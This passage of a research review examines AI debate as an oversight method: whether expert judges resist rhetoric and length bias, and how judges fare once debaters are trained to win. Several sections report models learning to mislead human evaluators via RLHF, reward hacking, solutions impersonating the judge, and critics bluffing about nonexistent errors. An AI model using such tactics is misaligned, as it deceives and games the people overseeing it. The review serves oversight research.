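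The judges did so well in consultancies that the researchers dropped the project in that form. If people who can't program can already tell when a single adviser is dishonest, the experiment can't show whether an opponent would protect them from a skilled deceiver. The judges had access to a search engine but visited less than one website per session on average.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reports a similar problem with GPT-4. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one, apparently because its lies were easy to catch. Dishonest human advisers fooled the judges 40% of the time. Newer models seem better at defending wrong answers. In Carro and colleagues' experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, judges were right about half the time after a consultancy.

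An experiment with expert judges would need questions too hard for specialists to answer immediately, rather than judges who know too little to answer them. The questions would also need known answers, and the debaters would have to understand the questions well enough to make a good case for either side.

### Knowing and believing

A judge can hold the accepted view on a subject without knowing much about it. Two debate experiments help separate belief from knowledge because both compare judges with different beliefs.

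Carro and colleagues asked each participant to choose between a true and a false general statement, such as whether anyone had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then asked a related question about American policy in the 1970s. The true answer was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it had funded some research and concluded that such flights were not viable. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The argument is catchy, but it should not persuade anyone who remembers that Concorde carried passengers faster than sound.

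Judges who began with the true general belief went from 61.7% correct to 70.2% after the debate, while those who began with the false one went from 20.0% to 44.4%. The debate narrowed the gap between the groups from 42 percentage points to 26. The remaining gap is the closest these experiments come to showing a benefit of knowledge, but many participants were probably guessing, and the researchers wrote the questions so that the general belief pointed toward the specific answer. They also did not vary the debaters' rhetoric, so the result does not show whether knowledge made judges less sensitive to presentation.

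In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about it. The mainstream group was right 64.2% of the time before the debates and 71.1% afterwards. The sceptics' accuracy rose from 62.0% to 69.0%. Agreeing with the scientific consensus on the pandemic gave people almost no advantage in judging individual claims.

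One claim, that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks, is true, but someone who strongly believes in masks might reject it. The judge's general belief in the supersonic example was the fact being debated, while in the COVID-19 experiment it was a broad attitude that didn't settle the questions. Selecting for mainstream views would not have produced better judges, and a credential could fail in the same way if it shows only that someone accepts a field's general outlook.

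The two groups differed more when they had a single adviser. The mainstream group's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 56.0%, while the sceptics' rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, the mainstream judges kept the right answer 39.5% of the time and the sceptics 60.9%. This may be because people who trust mainstream science are also more willing to trust an adviser who cites scientific papers, but Rahman and colleagues did not test this. The overall difference in accuracy between the groups was not significant once they controlled for participants' politics and experience with AI.

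An AI judge can also have knowledge and not use it. Before any debate, Claude Sonnet 4 answered about 85% of Carro and colleagues' questions correctly. When the researchers instructed it to hold the false general beliefs, it got 13% right before the debates and 8% afterwards. The model may have been following its instructions, so this is weak evidence of how human experts defend a mistaken view. But it shows that a test of what a judge knows may not predict the judge's verdicts.

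### The missing experiment

None of these studies had experts and laypeople judge the same debates in both plain and rhetorical versions. Liu and colleagues' method of applying rhetoric to either side would be a good starting point for such a study, but the debates would have to be on a subject in which people can have real expertise.

Suppose researchers recruited pharmacologists, structural engineers and laypeople, tested their knowledge instead of relying on job titles, and had everyone judge debates about both drugs and bridges. A pharmacologist would be an expert in half of the debates and an outsider in the other half. Comparing the same person's verdicts in the two subjects would largely control for differences in education, intelligence and patience. Including both professions would guard against the possibility that one set of debates was more persuasive.

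Each debate would need three versions: one with both sides in plain language, one with only the correct side rewritten to be more rhetorical, and one with only the incorrect side rewritten that way. No judge should see more than one version of the same debate. Specialists who aren't judging would check that the rewriting hadn't added or removed a reason. The experiment should ideally test jargon, confidence and length separately, since expertise may protect against one and not another. In some debates, the opponent should also be able to read the rewritten speech and respond to it.

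The questions should be difficult enough that experts get perhaps 70% right on their own. Researchers could ask each judge for an answer before the debate, as Carro and colleagues did, to measure what the judge already knew. They should then compare how far the rhetoric moved each group, in log-odds.

Testing whether expertise protects judges from rhetoric would take more judges than most debate studies have had. Suppose that laypeople are right 60% of the time and experts 75%, and that rhetoric sways laypeople as much as it swayed Liu and colleagues' participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in susceptibility, researchers would need about 560 verdicts on altered debates from each group if rhetoric had no effect on experts, and about 2,200 if experts were half as susceptible as laypeople. If each person judged 20 altered debates, each group would need 28 people in the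 first case and 110 in the second, and somewhat more in practice because one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other.

If the experts were more accurate but just as easily swayed by rhetoric, there would still be a case for using them, though debaters could still gain from rhetoric. If they resisted it only in their own field, each debate would need a judge who specialized in its subject. If pharmacologists resisted it equally well in debates about bridges, their resistance would probably not come from their knowledge of drugs, and it might be possible to find or train equally resistant judges who were much less scarce than experts.

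## Do experts who rate AI answers reward style less than lay raters?

Nobody has clearly shown that experts reward style less than lay raters do. Experts often rate the same material differently, and sometimes more strictly, but that doesn't mean style sways them less. Lawyers comparing AI-written legal work strongly favored longer answers, and researchers gave AI-generated ideas high scores that fell after other researchers tried the ideas out.

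Outside debate, AI training often relies on people who pick the better of two AI answers to a question. These raters have no opponent to point out padding, so their choices give some idea of how well expertise protects a judge working alone.

### Two experts and two crowdworkers

*Hybrid Preferences*, by Miranda and colleagues, introduced MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between AI answers. Two experts and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each comparison. The experts held a graduate degree in the relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025). *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that in about 39% of comparisons, the raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them thought the gap was more than slight.

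Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, measured how much style mattered to these raters. Answers with at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer won 73% of the votes, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. Answers with Markdown, which produces headings, bold text and bullet points, beat answers without it by the same odds.

These figures combine both groups, and Ferrara and colleagues give no separate figure for experts. The experts probably favoured longer answers too. If each group cast half the votes and the experts were indifferent to length, the crowdworkers would have had to pick the longer answer 96% of the time, which seems implausible. Whether the experts favoured longer answers less than the crowdworkers did is unknown. The preference is not necessarily a bias, since a longer answer may contain more useful information.

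### Estimating a rater's bias from votes

Ferrara and colleagues' method treats each vote as a mixture of quality and bias. For rater *k* choosing between answers A and B:

log-odds of preferring A = quality of A − quality of B + *θₖ* × (*δ*_A − *δ*_B)

Here *δ* is 1 if an answer has a given feature, such as being long, and 0 if it doesn't. *θₖ* is how strongly rater *k* favours that feature, like *b* in the toy model. Quality always affects the vote, but bias does so only when exactly one answer is long, because otherwise the last term is zero. Researchers fit the model to all the votes together, and can compare raters because several people judged the same pairs.

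The researchers then use these estimates in training, giving less weight to votes that a rater's bias would have predicted and more to votes that went against it.

The first test used 60 simulated raters with known biases. The raters compared answers signed with different names, and on average they favoured names associated with women. With about 400 votes from each rater, the estimated biases correlated at 0.95 with the true ones.

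The same experiment shows what can happen if training ignores a shared bias. When two answers were identical except for the name, the favoured name won about 72% of the votes. The researchers trained a small model on the votes with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that makes a model more likely to produce the kind of answer raters chose. Training raised the model's probability of signing with a woman's name from 50% to 96%. With BA-DPO, their bias-adjusted version, the probability was about 55%.

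Real votes had a similar effect on length. Standard training on MultiPref made the small model's answers a third longer on average, adding 96 tokens (words or parts of words). BA-DPO removed about half of the increase. The preference for Markdown was equally strong but barely changed how often the model used it, so training doesn't amplify every preference. Where it does, experts with a milder bias than the crowd might still teach a model to write much longer answers.

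### When every expert shares the bias

Ferrara and colleagues also prove that nobody can work out from the votes alone how much of a shared preference is bias. If we raise the quality of every long answer by some amount and lower every rater's bias toward length by the same amount, the two changes cancel and the model predicts the same votes.

An invented example shows why this matters for experts. Two answers differ only in that one includes extra detail. Experts prefer the longer one with log-odds of 0.6, or 65% of the time, and crowdworkers with log-odds of 1.0, or 73% of the time. At least three explanations fit:

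| What the extra detail is really worth | Experts' bias toward length | Crowdworkers' bias toward length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | +0.4 |
| 1.0 | −0.4 | 0 |

The gap between the groups is 0.4 in every row, so researchers can learn from votes whether experts favour length less than crowdworkers do, but not which group is right. If the extra detail is worth 1.0, the crowdworkers value it correctly and the experts undervalue it, perhaps because they already know what it explains.

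Researchers can't make even that comparison when all the raters are experts. They could still identify experts who favour length more than their colleagues do, but they couldn't tell a preference shared by all the experts from a judgement of quality. If they all overrated their field's jargon, training on their ratings would reward it, and adding more experts from the same field wouldn't help.

Researchers also have to specify in advance which feature to adjust for. The simulated raters had a second bias, toward names associated with Black people. When Ferrara and colleagues adjusted only for the gender bias, the model still signed with such names 99% of the time, and the adjustment removed only 28% of the shift toward women's names. To use this method with experts, researchers would have to guess which features sway them, and these may differ from the features that sway laypeople.

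Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the shared bias from a few votes by people known to be unbiased, but such people may be hard to identify. Debate researchers can detect bias more easily when they use questions with known answers, because if padding a wrong answer wins it more verdicts, the extra verdicts must be due to bias. Someone comparing two essays or two pieces of advice often has no correct answer to check against.

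Researchers could still use MultiPref to test whether experts favour length less than crowdworkers. One version of Ferrara and colleagues' model estimates a separate bias for each class of rater, but they report its results only for simulated classes. In those simulations, it ranked the classes correctly but underestimated the differences between them by about a third. About 18,000 of MultiPref's votes concern pairs with a clear difference in length. If each group cast half of those votes and the votes were independent, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.1 in log-odds between the groups. The votes aren't fully independent, so the gap would have to be somewhat larger.

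### Lawyers and long answers

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much length affects experts judging work in their own field. They recruited 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to judge AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, such as summarising a statute for a client. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each piece at one of three quality levels, following instructions about features such as precision, depth and nuance. The lawyers could skip tasks outside their expertise.

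When the lawyers compared two pieces, they chose the one meant to be better 67% of the time. Those pieces also tended to be longer, so the researchers rewrote the weaker piece in some pairs to reverse which one was longer, and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' original above-chance preference was associated with length.

This estimate assumes that being longer helps a piece as much as being shorter hurts it. If so, length accounted for 0.66 of the original preference and everything else for 0.34. Reversing the lengths leaves 0.34 − 0.66 = −0.32, meaning the lawyers tended to choose the weaker piece when it was longer.

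Yang and colleagues caution that this may not be a bias, because good legal work often has to cover exceptions and unlikely cases. A longer rewrite of the weaker piece may also have covered more. But the lawyers took a median of less than two minutes per comparison, and the researchers suggest that the lawyers may have used shortcuts to save time, such as favouring the longer piece. The elaboration likelihood model would predict this, since a lawyer who can analyse a contract may not be motivated to do so for the thirtieth time.

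The study had no lay raters, and crowdworkers might have favoured length even more. But it does show that experts' preferences can depend heavily on length, even in their own field. Nobody had trained the model to win these lawyers' approval, whereas researchers in another experiment trained models for approval, and those models learned to mislead programmers.

### Kind-sounding replies

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared experts with crowdworkers. Both groups read 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support, and rated the support on 21 measures, such as whether it validated the person's emotions. People wrote the replies, so the study is evidence about how the two groups read, but not specifically about how they rate AI answers.

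The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The median was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the experts at 0.60. Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 measures.

In one conversation, the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One crowdworker agreed, but others thought it validated the person's emotions, showed understanding or encouraged the person to say more. At least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the conversations in the same set that the experts found dismissive. No two experts disagreed in that way.

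The crowdworkers may have responded to a friendly tone while the experts looked at what the reply did. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers gave people credit for meaning well. But the researchers did not test the same reply in warmer and colder styles, so the difference between the two groups could also come from training in what counts as empathy, or from effort.

Generous ratings do less harm when a judge only has to pick the best reply, because adding a point to every reply doesn't change their order. The order changes only if the rater adds more to some replies than to others, such as those that sound warm but say little. Adding the same amount to every rating also lowers kappa, so the poor agreement between crowdworkers and experts may partly reflect generosity rather than disagreement about which replies are better.

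It isn't clear that the experts were right. On six of the measures, the researchers compared both groups' ratings with those of the people who had asked for support. The crowdworkers' median agreement with the support-seekers was 0.33, and the experts' was 0.11. Kumar and colleagues point out that the support-seekers may have inflated their ratings out of politeness, as the crowdworkers may have done. But if the aim is to make someone feel understood, that person's opinion matters at least as much as a theory of empathy. The experts and crowdworkers may have differed because they were judging different things.

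### Ideas that looked better on paper

Experts can also overrate something because its weaknesses aren't visible yet. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked natural language processing specialists to review research proposals without knowing whether a person or an AI model had written them. The reviewers rated the AI proposals as more novel than those by human experts.

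In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang then had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from AI and some from people. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours and wrote a short paper, which other specialists reviewed without knowing the idea's source. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and the human ideas ended up with higher scores on many measures.

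Reviewers can criticise different things in a finished paper than in a proposal, so some change in scores was likely. But the human ideas also went from proposal to paper, so the change of format doesn't easily explain why the AI ideas' scores fell more. The first reviews probably overrated the AI ideas' promise.

Polished writing is unlikely to be the main reason, because the researchers had used a language model to put all the proposals into the same style before the first reviews. The reviewers seem to have overrated the content. A proposal can describe a plausible experiment in plain language and still fail for reasons that appear only when someone runs it. In the toy model, this limits *s*, the pull of the evidence, and would affect even a judge who ignored presentation. The study had no lay reviewers, who might have been misled more, or might have found the proposals too technical to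 be excited about.

### How often experts agree

If experts often disagree about which answer is better, a debater's reward depends partly on which expert is judging. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only an estimated 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

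The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments they felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with members of a different pair, so the rise wasn't just due to partners persuading each other. Some of the original disagreements arose because one person had misread a proposal. The final benchmark keeps only the 92 confident comparisons in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five, and its estimated agreement is 77%.

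These agreement rates allow a rough estimate of the experts' accuracy. If each expert independently picks the better proposal with probability *p*, two experts agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 53% then implies that each is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% implies about 87%. The higher figure applies only to comparisons that the researchers selected for being clear. Both accuracy estimates are too high if the experts share a bias, such as a liking for ambitious proposals.

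Lawyers agreed with each other somewhat more than the safety researchers did before discussion. In *JudgmentBench*, a lawyer's choice between quality levels matched the majority of the other lawyers 66% of the time, although they had usually read different versions of the work.

Doctors also disagree about when an AI answer is too confident. For *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations, which often removed important details. Two independent clinicians judged whether 50 AI answers showed suitable uncertainty. They agreed on 74% of the answers (kappa 0.47), but one approved 52% and the other 70%. Training an AI on the more lenient clinician's judgments would therefore reward confident answers more often. Some of the disagreement may be due to the questions, since Afrasyab judged that 14 of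 the 33 shortened conversations could still be answered.

Four AI judges each approved between 66% and 84% of the same answers. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the answers that all four approved. The clinicians may have been warier of unsupported confidence than the AI judges, but the study had no lay raters, so it can't show whether medical training made the difference.

Averaging over several experts reduces the random part of such disagreement, but a shared preference for style remains and can make a panel look reliable. Asking experts how they decide may not reveal that preference either. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a language model imitate nine experts who had scored AI-generated business proposals. They first gave the model each expert's professional background. Adding the criteria that the expert claimed to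 use made the model's predictions worse for seven of the nine experts and better for one. The model was small and may have used the criteria badly, but the experts also described their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have partly rationalised their scores.

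## Does a more knowledgeable judge hold up when debaters are trained to win?

A more knowledgeable judge probably holds up better, but not indefinitely. In one experiment, AI judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones accepted fewer wrong answers after the debaters were trained to win, but even the best accepted about half. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with human experts, and the best-known study of people judging trained models has serious flaws.

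### How training enlarges a small weakness

Most studies of experts and rhetoric give every judge the same texts, whereas a debater trained to win learns which arguments a particular judge accepts. An argument that fools an expert once in fifty attempts would hardly show up in these studies, but it could become the debater's usual argument after training.

Suppose, for illustration, that a novice accepts 20% of the arguments a model writes for a wrong answer and an expert accepts 2%. If each attempt independently has a chance *a* of being accepted, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*. The model needs about 3 attempts for an even chance of fooling the novice and about 34 for the expert. After 200 attempts, it has a 98% chance of fooling the expert at least once. The expert's lower error rate makes the search for a convincing wrong argument about ten times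 longer. That helps most if the model can find the right answer sooner.

A judge's weakness can also carry over from one question to the next. Kenton and colleagues found that a model trained against an AI judge earned about as much reward on new problems as on its training problems. The gap was much larger for a model rewarded for correct answers. They suggest that a judge's errors are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If experts' errors are also similar across questions, a debater who discovers that a physicist trusts a certain kind of approximation too readily can exploit this in many later debates.

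Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, reports that picking the best of several attempts can have the same effect as training. Zhou also reports that the gap between how often the judge approves and how often the model is right can't exceed 1 − accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points from the judge's mistakes, while one that is right 40% of the time can gain up to 60. The judge's quality therefore matters most on questions that the debaters often get wrong.

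### People judging trained models

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to imitate human ratings, then train a language model to score well with it. Wen and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For programming, they replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

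People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question. For the programs, 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python had ten minutes each and could run the code.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
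|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more accurate. The programmers, who are the closest this study comes to domain experts, approved fewer wrong answers than the readers to begin with, but training the models increased their approval of wrong answers almost as much (by about 0.8 in log-odds, compared with 1.0 for the readers). However, the two groups evaluated different models on different tasks, and Wen and colleagues did not compare stronger and weaker evaluators on the same task.

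The student programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests. But training had made the programs harder to read, so the students relied more on testing. It had also made the wrong programs better at passing simple tests, which made that check less reliable.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found problems in the study's code. In the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The software also cut the passages so short that, in about 87% of cases, the model being trained could not have worked out the answer, which left it little to learn except how to persuade. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human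 evaluators also work with limited information.

Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the reading experiment with a newer model, and gave both the model and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but withheld information as in the original experiment, accuracy was near chance, but there was still no reward hacking. The original reward hacking therefore seems to have depended on the older model or other details of the setup.

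Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. This makes the result for programmers doubtful but doesn't refute it. They accept the general claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how large the effect is.

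The corrected experiment also gives some reason to think that a judge's knowledge helps. A reward model without the passage resembles a judge who can't check an answer. Once the reward model had the passage, answering correctly may have become the easier way to earn reward. But the model being trained received the full passage at the same time, so we can't credit all of the improvement to a better-informed judge.

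### What happens when the judge gets weaker

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a baseline in which the judge read a solution but no critique. In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as expected under judge hacking. Solutions increasingly used authoritative language and passages written as if by the judge or the critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge itself stayed the same. Testing the judge's ability before training would not have predicted how little of it the judge would use.

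With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Judge hacking became faster. In debates, the critic often bluffed about nonexistent errors, and the judge was easy to sway. When the first debater could answer the critique, accuracy with the weakened judge was almost as high as with the standard judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary runs, a rebuttal didn't help the standard judge, presumably because its verdicts were already reliable.

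This experiment is better evidence about the effect of care than of knowledge. The weakened judge was the same model with less room to think, so it resembles a hurried expert more than a patient novice. If the analogy holds, rushing could keep an expert from using much of what they know. A rebuttal might help, but it would also give the expert more to read.

Judges can also become careless when someone else seems to have done the checking. Elasky and colleagues, who did not train their debaters, found that in the two pairings where debate failed to help, judges checked answers much less often once a critic had spoken.

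Even with the standard judge, the critic won easily when there was no word limit. Kenton and colleagues concluded from this that debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented it, but they also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. This would probably be a greater loss with an expert judge, who could follow a longer technical explanation. Experts might also be less impressed by length, but the lawyers' preference for longer legal work gives little reason to expect this.

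A good enough judge can make honesty the easier strategy for a debater. When the researchers told the first debater to give wrong answers, it went back to solving the problems correctly during training. Training was less successful at correcting a critic told to mislead the weakened judge. The critic kept inventing errors, and the judge kept believing them.

### Better judges, compared directly

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two very small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to solve grade-school mathematics problems. Judges with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters each saw a problem and a solution and said whether the final answer was correct. No critic challenged the solution, so the setup was closer to consultancy than to debate.

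Before training, Wang measured each judge's discrimination, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A judge that guesses would have a discrimination of 50%. Wang then set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers at the start. The table shows the results for the smaller of the two trained models.

| Judge | Discrimination before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 |
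|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 74.0% | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 84.4% | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 88.5% | 16% | 47% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 76.2% | 45% | 91% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 84.2% | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 75.9% | 43% | 99% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 82.9% | 27% | 89% |

Within each family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers late in training. The best judge's log-odds of accepting a wrong answer also rose less, by about 1.5 compared with 2.8 for the 3-billion Qwen judge, so a better starting point doesn't fully explain its advantage. Either it gave less weight to whatever the model had learned to exploit, or the model had learned fewer ways to exploit it. It still accepted three times as many wrong answers as before, including 54% of those from the larger of the two trained models.

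Across all 12 combinations of judge and model, better discrimination was associated with shallower hacking (Spearman correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The true relationship could be weak, and the interval is probably too narrow because it treats combinations that share judges and models as independent. Each combination had only two to four training runs.

Judges that initially make similar numbers of mistakes can hold up differently as debaters are trained to win. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen, 8-billion-parameter Llama and 7-billion-parameter OLMo judges all initially accepted 27% or 28% of wrong answers, but ended at 86%, 76% and 89%. Two experts with the same test score might differ in the same way, and only testing them against persuasive debaters would show which was harder to mislead.

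The exploits were mostly ordinary mistakes written fluently. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and the best judge accepted the answer. An expert could easily catch this error, but might well miss it at the end of a long, otherwise correct solution.

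A better judge limited the loss of accuracy but did little to improve the models. On new problems, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% under the weakest Qwen judge and stayed at 33% under the strongest. Rewarding correct answers directly didn't clearly improve this model either, so its lack of progress can't be attributed to the judge. The larger model gained about 5 points from direct rewards but had no detectable gain under any judge.

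Wang also asked whether a judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the model it judges. The question is important for experts because future debaters may be far ahead of them. In one planned comparison, a judge with a larger lead but poorer discrimination succumbed 3.5 times sooner than a better judge with a smaller lead. That suggests an expert could still be useful after losing the lead, but 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it solved the problems about as well as that model, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about judges who are clearly less capable than the debaters.

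### How far AI judges can stand in for experts

Comparing larger and smaller AI judges tests general competence more than domain expertise. A larger model knows more about almost everything and usually reasons better, while a cardiologist may know much more than a statistician about hearts but less about probability. AI judges also tend to share training data and design with the debaters, so they may share blind spots with them that a person would not have, and lack some that a person would.

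The judges in both experiments were frozen, so they never learned from their mistakes. A human expert who saw the same dubious move in fifty debates might become suspicious, particularly if someone revealed the right answers to a few. But experts also get tired, and they can't supply enough verdicts for a training run, so developers would probably train a reward model on the experts' verdicts, as in RLHF. The debaters could then exploit the reward model's mistakes as well as the experts'.

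Testing judges on mathematics may also make them look more reliable than they are. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive arguments may be much harder to distinguish from sound ones when no answer is clearly correct.

### When debaters know more than the experts

In some fields, the debaters can already outperform the experts who would judge them. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and code execution, solved 49 of the 50 for under $3 each on average.

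At first, Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes. When the researchers consulted the specialists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. In every such case, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. If the original solutions had determined the reward in training, Astra would have been penalized for correct answers.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They asked physicists to examine six sets of test questions, each in their own subfield. Of 308 apparent errors by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the physicists attributed only 19 to the model, 95 to grading mistakes, and 194 to faulty questions or reference answers. In one set of 50 questions written by experts, 30 were faulty. For four of the six sets, the physicists reviewed only questions the model had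 failed on every attempt, so the audit can't show how often a faulty reference answer made a wrong answer look right.

An expert who only compares a debater's answer with their own could therefore be a poor judge. The expert also can't defer to the model when it argues for both answers, so they have to check the step on which the debaters disagree.

Specialists seem to be good at this kind of checking. The physicists who supplied the *TheoPhysEval* problems found their own errors once they had a reason to look again, and Ansari and colleagues' reviewers repaired 29 of the 30 faulty questions. In a debate, an opponent could similarly direct an expert's attention to the disputed step. The expert would not need to solve the whole problem faster or more reliably than the debaters.

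An expert judge can also recognize when the question is at fault. One problem asked for the lowest energy of a magnetic system without defining the units of spin, and the two standard conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four. Two debaters could defend different answers, each with a correct calculation, and a judge without the relevant background might reward the one who sounded more certain. A specialist would notice the missing convention and refuse to pick a winner until someone supplied it.

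An outside expert may be especially valuable when both debaters make the same mistake. In another problem, a projectile explodes in flight. All four of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts applied a rule about the centre of mass to the fragments' landing points, but the rule describes the fragments at a single moment, and they can land at different times. If this model played both sides of a debate, the critic might well miss the error, leaving only the judge to catch it.

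But finding a flaw may not be enough because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. Their judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, so after finding a flaw it might have to work out the answer for itself. An expert is more likely to be able to tell whether the answer is still correct, but this gets harder as the problems move beyond what experts can solve. Rewarding sound reasoning as well as the final answer would make the judge's task easier, though it would also penalise some correct answers.

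Experts also have limited breadth. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems, all of which Astra covered. Even a single theme, such as quantum field theory, may be too broad for one specialist.

Chandra and colleagues think experts still have an advantage in choosing which problems to work on. In their experience, AI agents tend to propose questions about details that physicists find uninteresting, and are not good at replacing an intractable problem with a simpler one that is still worth solving. They say they can't quantify these impressions. An expert's judgement might therefore be most useful in debates about what research to pursue, but those debates rarely have a known answer to train or test the judge on. Experts also often disagree on these questions, as the safety researchers did in *TASTE*.

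## Can choosing experts replace training judges to discount rhetoric?

Choosing experts can probably replace debiasing training only on questions where the experts check every claim that matters. On other questions, expertise and training correct partly different mistakes, and a trained expert should do better than an untrained expert or a trained novice. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches in debates, so most of the evidence comes from forecasting and exam marking.

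### The argument for skipping the training

Someone who wanted to rely on experts alone could argue as follows:

1. Experts can check the debaters' claims directly.
2. A judge who can check a claim has no need of presentation cues.
3. A judge who has no need of cues isn't swayed by them.
4. Experts therefore need no debiasing training.

Experts can often check claims in their own field, as physicists did with their own solutions in *TheoPhysEval*. But debates can cross into other fields, and a cardiologist may have to trust a statistical argument they can't check.

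Even in their own field, experts can find cues useful because checking takes time. The lawyers who favoured longer documents may have used length as a shortcut.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people ignore cues they don't need. Repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew the right answers, and the order of the examples swayed philosophers' judgments about puzzles that many of them teach. Neuroscientists did resist irrelevant neuroscience, but that is only one kind of cue.

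A small extension of the toy model shows how much of the argument survives. Let *c* be the share of the important claims that a judge actually checks, and suppose that presentation sways the judge only on the rest. Let *t* be the share of the remaining sway that training removes. Then:

sway that remains = (1 − *c*) × (1 − *t*) × the sway of an untrained novice who checks nothing

Suppose an expert checks 60% of the important claims, and training halves the sway of claims a judge doesn't check. An untrained expert is then swayed 40% as much as an untrained novice, a trained novice 50% as much, and a trained expert 20% as much. Training reduces sway by 50 percentage points for the novice but only 20 for the expert, so expertise makes training less valuable, though not worthless unless the expert checks every important claim (*c* = 1).

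The model leaves out one benefit of training. Besides making experts suspicious of style, a good course might persuade them to check more claims, which would raise *c*.

### Training, teamwork and selection in a forecasting tournament

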